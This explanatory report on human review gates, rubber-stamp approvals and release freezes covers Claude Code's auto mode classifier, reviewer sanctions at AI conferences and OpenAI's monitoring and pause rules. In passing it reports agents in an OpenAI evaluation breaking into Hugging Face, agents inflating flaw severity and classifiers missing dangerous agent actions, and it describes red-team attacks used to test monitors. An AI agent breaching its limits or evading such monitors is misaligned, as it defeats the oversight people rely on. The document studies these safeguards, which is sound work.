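Feedback also distorts the catch rate. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the rise. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so this is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly. If it does, a reviewer who has just learned of a missed seed will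 read the next change more carefully than usual, and clustered seeds will inflate the measured catch rate.

Every few months, the company could test whether its seeds are recognisable by showing reviewers a mixture of old seeds and real faults from past changes and asking them which are which. If they do clearly better than guessing, the catch rate has begun to measure how well they know the seeds, and the company needs new ones.

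## What happens when people approve without reading or go around the gate?

A release gate that requires somebody to click "approve" cannot make them read the output first. This is the main objection to such gates and to every other design that relies on a record of reviews. An approval is empty if the person who recorded it did not examine the output.

A gate can encourage reviewers to approve changes without reading them. In the running example, with a gate on each change, 80 changes a day go live if reviewers read them properly, and two of those are faulty. If reviewers approve everything on sight, all 120 go live, six of them faulty, but the queue disappears and review coverage reaches 100%. Before the company had a gate, a reviewer could skip a change, and the records would show that it hadn't been reviewed. Now skipping a change holds up a colleague's work, so a reviewer who is short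 of time has a reason to approve it unread.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

The largest test so far of people approving without reading involves Claude Code, a coding agent that traditionally asks its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people answering these prompts and "auto mode", in which a classifier (a language model that judges each command) allows or blocks commands instead.

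A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. It published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other two results follow by subtraction:

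| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Chance can't explain the gap, since the margin of error on the testers' figure is about two percentage points. Having the testers review what the classifier let through would have stopped very few more commands, because they refused only six of those 116.

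People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make each swap. If most of the people who reached 50 prompts had clicked through quickly from the start, fatigue explains only part of the fall.

When Anthropic published these figures, it was justifying its plan to make auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command could not have damaged anything they cared about. People probably look harder at commands that could delete their own files, but they also usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

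The study also measured a narrow kind of review, the permission prompt, which interrupts someone during a task and requires a decision within seconds. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had to deliver working code fixed 39% of the silent faults. The 13.6% figure is a reason to worry about frequent, small approvals, but a company shouldn't use it to estimate how often its reviewers miss faults in a whole code change.

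### Prompts, plans and ways around both

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a larger piece of work. This suggests that people examine a proposal more closely when it comes once, before the work begins, and is large enough to compare with what they wanted. A company might therefore get more from its reviewers by asking them to approve one plan for ten related changes than by interrupting them at every command.

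However, neither percentage measures how often reviewers catch serious problems. Most commands are safe, and if 3% of them deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A plan gives people much more to disagree with, and many who reject one probably just want a different feature or a simpler approach. Nobody has planted serious flaws in plans to see how many people notice. A fair test would put the same dangerous step into a plan for one group and into a single prompt for another, then compare how often each group catches it. Even a good plan covers only what the agent intends to do, so someone or something still has to check that the agent follows it.

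Many users avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can do almost anything with a short Python program. The share with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some time, 62% had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

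People have good reason to remove a check that interrupts them a hundred times a day and is nearly always unnecessary. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A company that wants its gate to last should count how often it interrupts people unnecessarily. It should also review the exceptions people have made, because a rule written in a hurry may still apply a year later.

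### Why people miss rare faults

People miss faults partly because they are tired or impatient. They also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they are trying to find them.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also gave up sooner, often answering "no" in less time than it normally took to find one.

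Professionals show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in a set of mammograms when they read it in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed 30% when the researchers slipped the same set into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows why this can happen to a sensible person. Let p be the share of items that contain a fault. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should report a fault only when:

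L > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the item has a fault than if it doesn't. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an objection is justified only when L exceeds 1 if half the items are faulty, 19 if 5% are, and 99 if 1% are. At the 1% rate, a reviewer therefore needs very strong evidence before objecting, and the threshold returns to 1 only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for the company, but the reviewer often has more to lose from a false alarm, which leads to an argument with a colleague that afternoon, than from a missed fault, which may never be traced to the person who approved it.

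Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory effect carries over. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, 2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. This suggests that volunteers had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and often noticed the mistake a moment too late. Wolfe's group later found that an undo button did not help when the targets were harder to recognise. Reviewers of agents' work probably make both kinds of error. A short delay before an approval takes effect would help with the first kind and has almost no downside, but would not help a reviewer who never understood the fault.

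The effect also complicates the case for automated tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. If reviewers miss faults at the rates in Wolfe's first experiment, they let 16 through. If better tests remove 90 of the faults first, the reviewers see ten and miss three. The company is much better off with the tests, but its reviewers miss nearly twice as large a share of the faults that reach them, and those faults are probably the subtle ones.

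Practice can partly counteract the effect. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's performance in the periods without feedback that followed. A company could start each review session with a few short practice changes, about half of them faulty, and show the reviewer the answers before the real work begins.

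### Making people think before they approve

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think about a decision before they can complete it. The idea came from medicine, where the physician Pat Croskerry and others proposed such steps to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that came to mind. Norman's forcing functions also block the next action, but this kind does so to change how someone thinks.

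In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions. They asked 199 people to lower the carbohydrates in meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, others had to wait for it, and a third group saw it only if they asked. Together, these participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they still followed many of them. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

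A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

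A company could ask code reviewers to write one sentence on what a change should do before the screen shows it, or to name the riskiest line before the approve button works. If that adds three minutes to a 12-minute review, the two reviewers in the running example can finish 64 changes a day instead of 80. Three minutes is a lot to add to every change, but reasonable for the ten a day that affect payments. The question also has to be one that reviewers can't answer without reading the change. If the same sentence will do for every change, people will paste it in, much as the drivers in the Tesla study learned to nudge the wheel. Reviewers could also have a language model write the sentence, so a company that relies on such answers would need to plant faults to find out whether the extra step was working.

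### Can required review make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do harm even when everybody obeys the rule. He examined 41 policies that call on people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. The policies assume that officials can recognise a bad recommendation and overrule it, but Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't. The requirement then helps shield a flawed algorithm from criticism, because the agency can point to the person who makes the final decision. It also shifts blame from those who chose the system to the clerk who approved its output.

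If people at a company refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's figures, about 86 of every 100 go ahead with an approval attached. After an accident, the record will show that a named engineer gave permission. The company looks more careful than one with no prompts, although it is only slightly safer.

Green proposes that an agency would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for that decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public would then be able to examine the justification.

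Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) give a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop*. They point out that catching errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person, who may also be needed to explain a decision, take responsibility for it, treat the person affected with respect or slow the process down. A reviewer who catches few errors can still do some of these jobs. But they agree that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for, and that a person chosen for one purpose may be badly equipped for another.

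A second reply applies to forcing functions in particular. Halting a pipeline when reviews are missing shows whether people are still taking part, whether or not they catch anything. Green's objection applies when a company also presents the approvals as evidence of safety. The company should then publish its reviewers' catch rate as well. It can measure that rate by seeding errors, which takes a few hours' work a week. The agencies in Green's survey would find this much harder, because the right answer in court or welfare decisions is often unknown. If a company finds that its reviewers catch one serious fault in seven, it has good reason to give its agents fewer powers, even if its approval records are complete.

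### When reviewers lose something of their own

Reviewers may take more care if they face personal consequences for neglect. AI conferences have tested this on thousands of people since 2025. They rely on unpaid reviewers, most of whom have also submitted papers, so the organisers can base how they treat a researcher's own papers on the reviews that researcher owes to others.

The mildest version is a true forcing function. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, adopted it in 2025 from the data-mining conference KDD. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues explain in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* that authors who have not finished their assigned reviews cannot see the reviews of their own papers, and neither can their co-authors. Authors have a limited period in which to answer criticism, so each day of delay leaves them less time to respond. Finishing the work ends the penalty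 at once, which gives co-authors a strong reason to press the late reviewer.

The rule fails open two days before the response period ends, when everyone gets access, so a team loses at most five days. Gross negligence carries a harsher sanction, rejection of the reviewer's own papers. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* extends the withholding rule to area chairs in 2026. Area chairs are the researchers who supervise reviewers and summarise their verdicts.

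In 2025, CVPR, a computer vision conference, went straight to rejecting the papers of irresponsible reviewers. Area chairs could flag a review as "highly irresponsible" if, for example, it was one sentence long or a language model had written it, but not for a misunderstanding or a difference of opinion. ICCV, another vision conference, also threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who missed the deadline, and sent warnings to their co-authors.

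ACL Rolling Review, a review service shared by language-processing conferences, introduced similar penalties in *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025). Irresponsible reviewers and their co-authors must sit out a round of submissions. EMNLP, the first conference to apply the penalties, started with the clearest cases, people who had at least three papers to review, submitted no reviews and gave no notice. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, a general machine-learning conference, acted in 2026 against reviewers who had broken its rules on using language models.

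| Conference | Main reason for the sanction | Number affected |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Abandoned or extremely poor reviews | 19 papers |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Gross negligence | 11 papers |
| EMNLP 2025 | No reviews submitted, despite reminders | 69 of 13,048 reviewers |
| ICML 2026 | Forbidden use of language models | 497 papers, 398 reviewers |

These numbers mostly reflect what the organisers could prove. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in its main track, and it is hard to believe that bad reviewing affected only 11 papers. ICML, which had a much larger total, used automated detection. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, reports that ICML's hidden watermarks flagged about 1% of all reviews, and expects the method to catch fewer people as reviewers learn about it.

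Zhong argues that rejection is too blunt to improve ordinary reviewing, because organisers can use it only against flagrant offenders and most bad reviews are subtler. A reviewer might write "needs more experiments" on every paper, or misread a basic fact and refuse to reconsider. Zhong also believes that compelling everyone to review makes the problem worse, since people who are too busy or lack the expertise will do the minimum needed to protect their own papers, which is the conference equivalent of an empty approval. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* describes a related problem, in which some reviewers raised a paper's score just to end a discussion with its authors, then stayed silent or critical when they talked privately to the area chair.

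It is unclear whether the sanctions reduced late reviews. Koniusz and colleagues cite KDD's experience but give no figures, and neither the NeurIPS chairs' account nor NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) compares the share of late reviews before and after the rule. The organisers must have these numbers, because their software records when each review arrives, and publishing them would settle the question with little effort.

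Older data from the same conference hint that chasing late reviewers can make scores less consistent. In 2014, NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees' scores agreed less as the organisers chased late reviewers, then agreed more during discussion. The uncertainty is wide, and the paper cautions against reading much into the pattern. Giving reviewers more time is gentler but slower. In a study presented to the Peer Review Congress, late reviews fell from 27% to 22% when reviewers had 21 days, but the median review took 19 days to arrive instead of 13.

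Authors also tried to get around the rules. From April 2024, ACL Rolling Review required each paper to supply a volunteer reviewer, and some big laboratories named the same senior researcher for all their papers. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) works out mathematically how authors can choose nominees to reduce their risk of rejection under the rules of ICLR, another AI conference. After EMNLP announced its sanctions, some authors asked to remove the negligent colleague from their paper so that it could go ahead. The chairs refused because their authorship rules don't allow this.

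Pressure on reviewers cannot make up for a shortage of them either. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions, up 62% since January, while the number of qualified reviewers rose 23% to 10,636. The editors increased the compulsory workload and admitted that quality might suffer. In October they limited submissions to what reviewers can handle, much as a company can place a limit on its agents. A paper is now guaranteed a review only if it brings a qualified person who will do a share of the work, and the rest enter a lottery. Each such person can cover at most two papers, which closes the loophole that the big laboratories had used.

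Zhong proposes adding rewards through a points scheme that nobody has yet tried. Reviewers would earn points, say one for a standard review and three more for an outstanding one, and spend them across conferences. Five points might excuse someone from an assignment, and 100 might pay for registration. The scheme would also allow small penalties for small failings, which rejection can't do. But giving a point for every completed review would reward empty reviews as well as careful ones, so somebody would have to judge quality.

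A software company can copy the withholding rule fairly easily if its engineers review one another's agents. An engineer's own changes would wait until that engineer had finished the day's assigned reviews. To discourage empty approvals, the assigned work should include an occasional planted error, and an engineer who misses one should have to review that batch again. The wait should last hours and end automatically, because managers would hesitate to enforce a penalty as harsh as rejecting a paper.

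### Letting a machine approve most actions

Anthropic instead concludes from its study that people should stop approving most individual actions. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project's folder, go ahead without a check. A classifier judges the rest in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. Together they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone.

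The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that an agent could not use them to get an action approved. Human reviewers can still see those explanations and could be persuaded by them. Auto mode also disables the broad rules that users wrote to avoid approval prompts, so an old exception for Python no longer lets commands run unchecked.

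When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends, so this part of the design fails closed. A person asked at this point also has a better chance of deciding well than someone on their fiftieth routine prompt. Problems are far more common in sessions with repeated blocks, which should counteract the rare-fault effect.

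The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it, for example by reading "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The fallback may not prevent such errors. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³) before anybody was called. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

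One advantage of a classifier is that a company can test it far more thoroughly than a person. No amount of testing would keep a human reviewer as alert at the five-hundredth prompt as at the first. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

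Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Because users had chosen their own mode, the difference may partly reflect differences between the users and their work. The result still agrees with the experiment with the testers. The classifier probably reviews frequent, small decisions better than users do.

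However, the classifier, like an automated test, cannot show that people have stopped reviewing, so a company that adopts it still needs a backlog cap or an expiring permission for the finished work. These safeguards may matter more than before. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. With the same increase, the agents in the running example would make 150 changes a day, and the two reviewers, still reading 80, would cover 53% of them instead of 67%.

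## When does stopping do more harm than carrying on?

Every forcing function assumes that the stopped state is safe. A microwave oven harms nobody while it is off, so an interlock can keep it off for as long as the door is open. But patients still need treatment when a hospital stops giving a drug, and attackers keep looking for a way in when a company stops patching its servers. A release gate that fails closed blocks urgent fixes as well as cosmetic changes.

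Wan and Bolton describe this as a trade-off between constraint and resilience, which is a system's ability to keep or regain stable operation when something fails. People sometimes rescue a failing system by doing something its designers never anticipated, and a strict forcing function can block the rescue as well as the error. Wan and Bolton therefore recommend the least restrictive constraint that still prevents the error. They rank interlocks as the most restrictive and lockouts as the least, because a lockout blocks only the actions that make up the error. A company with too many unread changes could lock its agents out of releasing new features but still let them release repairs.

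### Comparing the two harms

It is worth holding a change for review if the review prevents more harm than the delay causes:

p × d × H > c × T

Here p is the chance that the change is faulty, d is the chance that a reviewer finds the fault, H is the harm if the fault goes live, c is the harm from each day's delay, and T is the delay in days.

Suppose the agents in the running example write a fix for a security flaw in the company's live servers. As before, 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers find half the faults. If a faulty fix costs $20,000, a review saves an average of $500 (0.05 × 0.5 × 20,000). Each day the flaw stays open, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 attack, so delay costs an average of $200 a day.

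| Wait for review | Harm that review prevents | Harm from the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $500 | $8 | Review first |
| 1 day | $500 | $200 | Review first |
| 2.5 days | $500 | $500 | No difference |
| 15 days | $500 | $3,000 | Release now, review later |

When each change has to pass a gate, a new change waits 2.5 days if the gate has been running for five days, and 15 days if it has been running for 30. Because the wait grows, holding this repair is right in the first few days but wrong by the second week, even though the gate and the repair are the same.

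The quality of review matters too. If reviewers catch only one fault in seven, a review prevents about $143 in harm, and the repair should wait no more than 17 hours.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough. The comparison also leaves out the gate's other benefit, revealing that people have stopped reviewing. If the company released every change whose delay looked harmful, its pipeline could again run for months without reviewers. The company would do better to use the comparison to choose a few exceptions in advance.

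### A drug alert that doctors could not dismiss

Taking warfarin, which reduces blood clotting, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause serious bleeding. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing the two together. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either the new alert or standard practice. The alert was "nearly" a hard stop because prescribers who saw it could continue only by calling the pharmacy, according to HCPLive.

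The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the group with the near-hard stop (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the alerts followed only 342 of 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, or about one in 26.

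After six months, the university's review board ended the trial early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the stricter alert led them to drop roughly 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 extra orders dropped. The main result is based on prescribing decisions rather than bleeds, so it doesn't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. Even a doctor giving up on a necessary drug is counted as a success. A software company would make the same mistake if it counted every change its gate held back as a fault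 avoided, so it should also record what happened while those changes waited. In Strom's trial, the delays were found because the researchers were monitoring for harm.

Later reviews support using hard stops sparingly. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as an alert that either blocks an action completely or requires a third party to override the block. They call such alerts increasingly common but sometimes problematic. According to TechTarget's report on the review, two of the studies found that users accepted hard stops well, and one of those studies attributed this to how rarely the alerts appeared. Powers and colleagues want hospitals to assess possible harms carefully and involve users throughout the design.

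*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. The harms it notes are treatment delays in Strom's trial and a rise in surgical wound infections after an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Because the review covers many kinds of alert, its generally good results are not evidence that blocking doctors works better than warning them.

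### Security flaws that wait for people

AI now finds security flaws faster than people can check and repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. The company also searches open-source software itself. External security firms try to reproduce the flaws that its models find, then write reports for the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, which stood as follows on 2 November:

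| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an external firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this process | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without the external check | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers after a report | 629 |

The external check works like a release gate on reports. It spares maintainers many false alarms, but any real flaw stays open while its report waits. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because capacity is limited. Meanwhile, other people, including attackers, may find the same flaws independently. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

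Skipping the check gets reports to maintainers sooner but leaves the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports about it did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They had not yet assessed the other nine. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

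Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that records the status of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the November ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That would mean maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the reported flaws.

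This understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the dashboard counts 629 patched flaws, of which only 217 are labeled "fixed" in the ledger. The label also lags behind the patches. The ledger gained 15 fixed findings between Garrity's September and November reviews, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own software. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone of its criticism.

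Other omissions make the remaining danger hard to judge. Some of the 4,866 reports may be false alarms, and more than half entered this category after the September review, so maintainers may not have had them for long. A patch also protects only users who install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installations.

The figures show that finding flaws has outpaced fixing them, so waiting an extra week for code review could leave many known flaws open for that week. They don't show that review causes the delay, since a maintainer may not have read the report yet or may still be writing the patch. They also don't justify releasing patches unread, because a bad patch can break software that millions of people use.

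Most flaws probably don't justify an exception to review. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. A company should save its exceptions for flaws that attackers are using or could easily use. A person should decide which flaws qualify, because agents that could exempt a repair by calling it critical would exempt too many. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers called only 51.3% critical or high.

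### Making a stop less costly

The delay is usually the easiest part of the comparison to change. If an on-call reviewer can read an urgent repair within an hour, the delay in the example costs $8, and the company can have a repair that is both fast and reviewed. A second reviewer should be on call in case the first does not answer.

AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends giving reviewers a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions, so they can decide quickly. Reviewers should still read the change before the agent's reasoning, because the reasoning may make a bad change sound sensible.

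Exempting low-risk work also shortens the wait for everything else. If a third of the company's 120 daily changes are trivial, such as corrections to help pages, the two reviewers can keep up with the other 80. Somebody should read a few exempt changes each week to check that they are trivial.

A company can also return to the last version that people have fully reviewed. Stopping releases when the backlog reaches its cap still leaves up to 200 unread changes live, so it does little if those changes are the main worry. When the backlog is full and reviewers take the oldest change first, the last fully reviewed version is about two and a half days old, which is usually recent enough to restore.

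Older versions are harder to restore. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a hypothetical Google service with a fault that engineers fail to fix for more than two weeks. By then, undoing two weeks of daily releases is impractical. Limiting how long changes can go unread therefore also helps keep it practical to restore an old version. However, restoring an old version cannot recall emails or payments, and it removes any security fixes made since. Reviewers would have to read those fixes first so that the company could add them back.

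### Keeping overrides rare

Some emergencies will still be too urgent to wait for a reviewer, so the company needs an override, a recorded way to proceed without the required review. Each override should cover one version of one change and expire within a few hours if unused. AWS recommends logging who made each decision, when and why. Somebody must also review the change afterwards, and that review needs its own forcing function, such as stopping ordinary releases if nobody has read the change within 24 hours.

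Overrides tend to become routine because most of them turn out well. With the fault and catch rates above, reviews find a problem in only one change in 40. If a team overrides the gate ten times, there is a 78% chance (0.975¹⁰) that none of the skipped reviews would have found a problem. The team may then conclude that overriding is safe and do it for smaller emergencies.

A gate that stops too many harmless changes speeds this up. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) warns that numerous alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with unimportant ones. If overrides keep rising, the company should first check whether its gate is holding changes that nobody needs to read.

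An organization can also limit overrides to, say, two a month. Some software teams do something similar with "silver bullets", a fixed number of tokens that a senior person can use to release something during a freeze. Unused overrides should expire at the end of the month, or a team could save up enough to ignore the gate for a week. Once a team reaches the limit, it should still be able to get another override with an executive's approval, since an attack may come on the last day of the month.

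Another option is to tighten the backlog cap after each override. Suppose the company lowers its cap of 200 by 20 for every override in the past 30 days. If the backlog is full after an override, reviewers must clear 20 changes before the agents can release any more, which takes about a quarter of a working day. Releases then resume at the usual 80 a day. The penalty is small and automatic. After five overrides the cap is 100, so if both reviewers stopped work with an empty backlog, releases would end in under a day instead of nearly two. The cap should not fall below about 40, or reviewers may run out of changes to read during the day.

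### Google's error budgets

Google has long used automatic release freezes with written exceptions. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) explains how they work. A team sets a target for its service, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail to answer 1,000 of them successfully. If it fails more than that, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most serious bugs until the service meets its target again. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

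Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* also exempts fixes for whatever caused the errors. A review gate needs a similar exception. If the software that records reviews breaks, the company must be able to release a fix without a recorded review.

Alex Bramley, a Google reliability engineer, told the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering that feature freezes work because new features can't reach users until the service is reliable again. Managers therefore lend a few engineers to fix the problem and unblock everyone else. But product teams often argue that the policy doesn't apply to them, so Bramley advises getting an executive's backing before the first dispute. The arguments are worst when a service produces slightly too many errors for weeks, because nobody finds that alarming. A slowly growing backlog of unread changes is likely to provoke the same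 arguments.

Google freezes releases less readily than the simple rule requires. Tipton and Bramley consider an outage in which half of all requests fail for an hour. It uses about 70% of a 30-day error budget, and the service's normal errors use up the rest. Releases still continue if engineers find the cause and expect no repeat. Releases can stop if the outage looks likely to recur, or if its cause is still unknown after a week. Google Cloud (2018) accepts that a month-long freeze may be impractical, but says the team should at least slow its releases drastically.

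The rule doesn't work for very large outages. In *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin*, a 2019 conference talk, an audience member asked Google's Rensin about an outage that had used perhaps 50 times its budget, which would have meant a freeze of several years. Rensin replied that Google in effect declares bankruptcy in such cases: it stops trying to make up the excess and investigates why the system was so fragile.

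An error budget can't replace a forcing function for review, because it reacts only to failures that the company measures. A pipeline could release unread changes for months without exceeding its budget if faults in those changes caused no measured errors. An error-budget freeze may also last until an old outage drops out of the four-week window, whereas people can end a review stop as soon as they have read the changes.

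Still, a company that introduces a cap with 1,200 changes already unread may need to set most of them aside. Reading them all would take its two reviewers 15 working days. If 100 of the changes affect payments, the reviewers could read those and a random sample of 100 others in two and a half days. The company would record the remaining 1,000 as unreviewed and decide whether to read them too based on the faults found in the sample.

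## Which of these designs do frontier AI developers use?

Most safeguards at the large AI developers stop work only when somebody finds a problem and decides to act. If the staff stopped looking, they would find fewer problems, and such safeguards would let the work go faster. OpenAI has gone furthest towards a forcing function for review. Its rules from 2026 differ mainly in what happens when people do nothing:

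| OpenAI's rule | What people have to do | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| August alert rule | Show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | The activity continues unless somebody pauses it |
| September alert rule | Acknowledge the alert in time | The training run pauses automatically |
| Leaders' vetoes | Object to a training run | A veto alone would let the run go ahead |
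| Central stop system | Approve a safety case for the job | The system refuses to let agents work on it |
| Stage review | Complete a safety review of the model | The model may not advance to wider use |

### Alerts that nobody answers

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company expanded afterwards. Detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

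If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity".

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because staff don't have to show that anything dangerous is happening. But the pause still depends on them, so training continues if the page goes out at three in the morning and nobody wakes up. A pause would also delay the work of one of the three teams.

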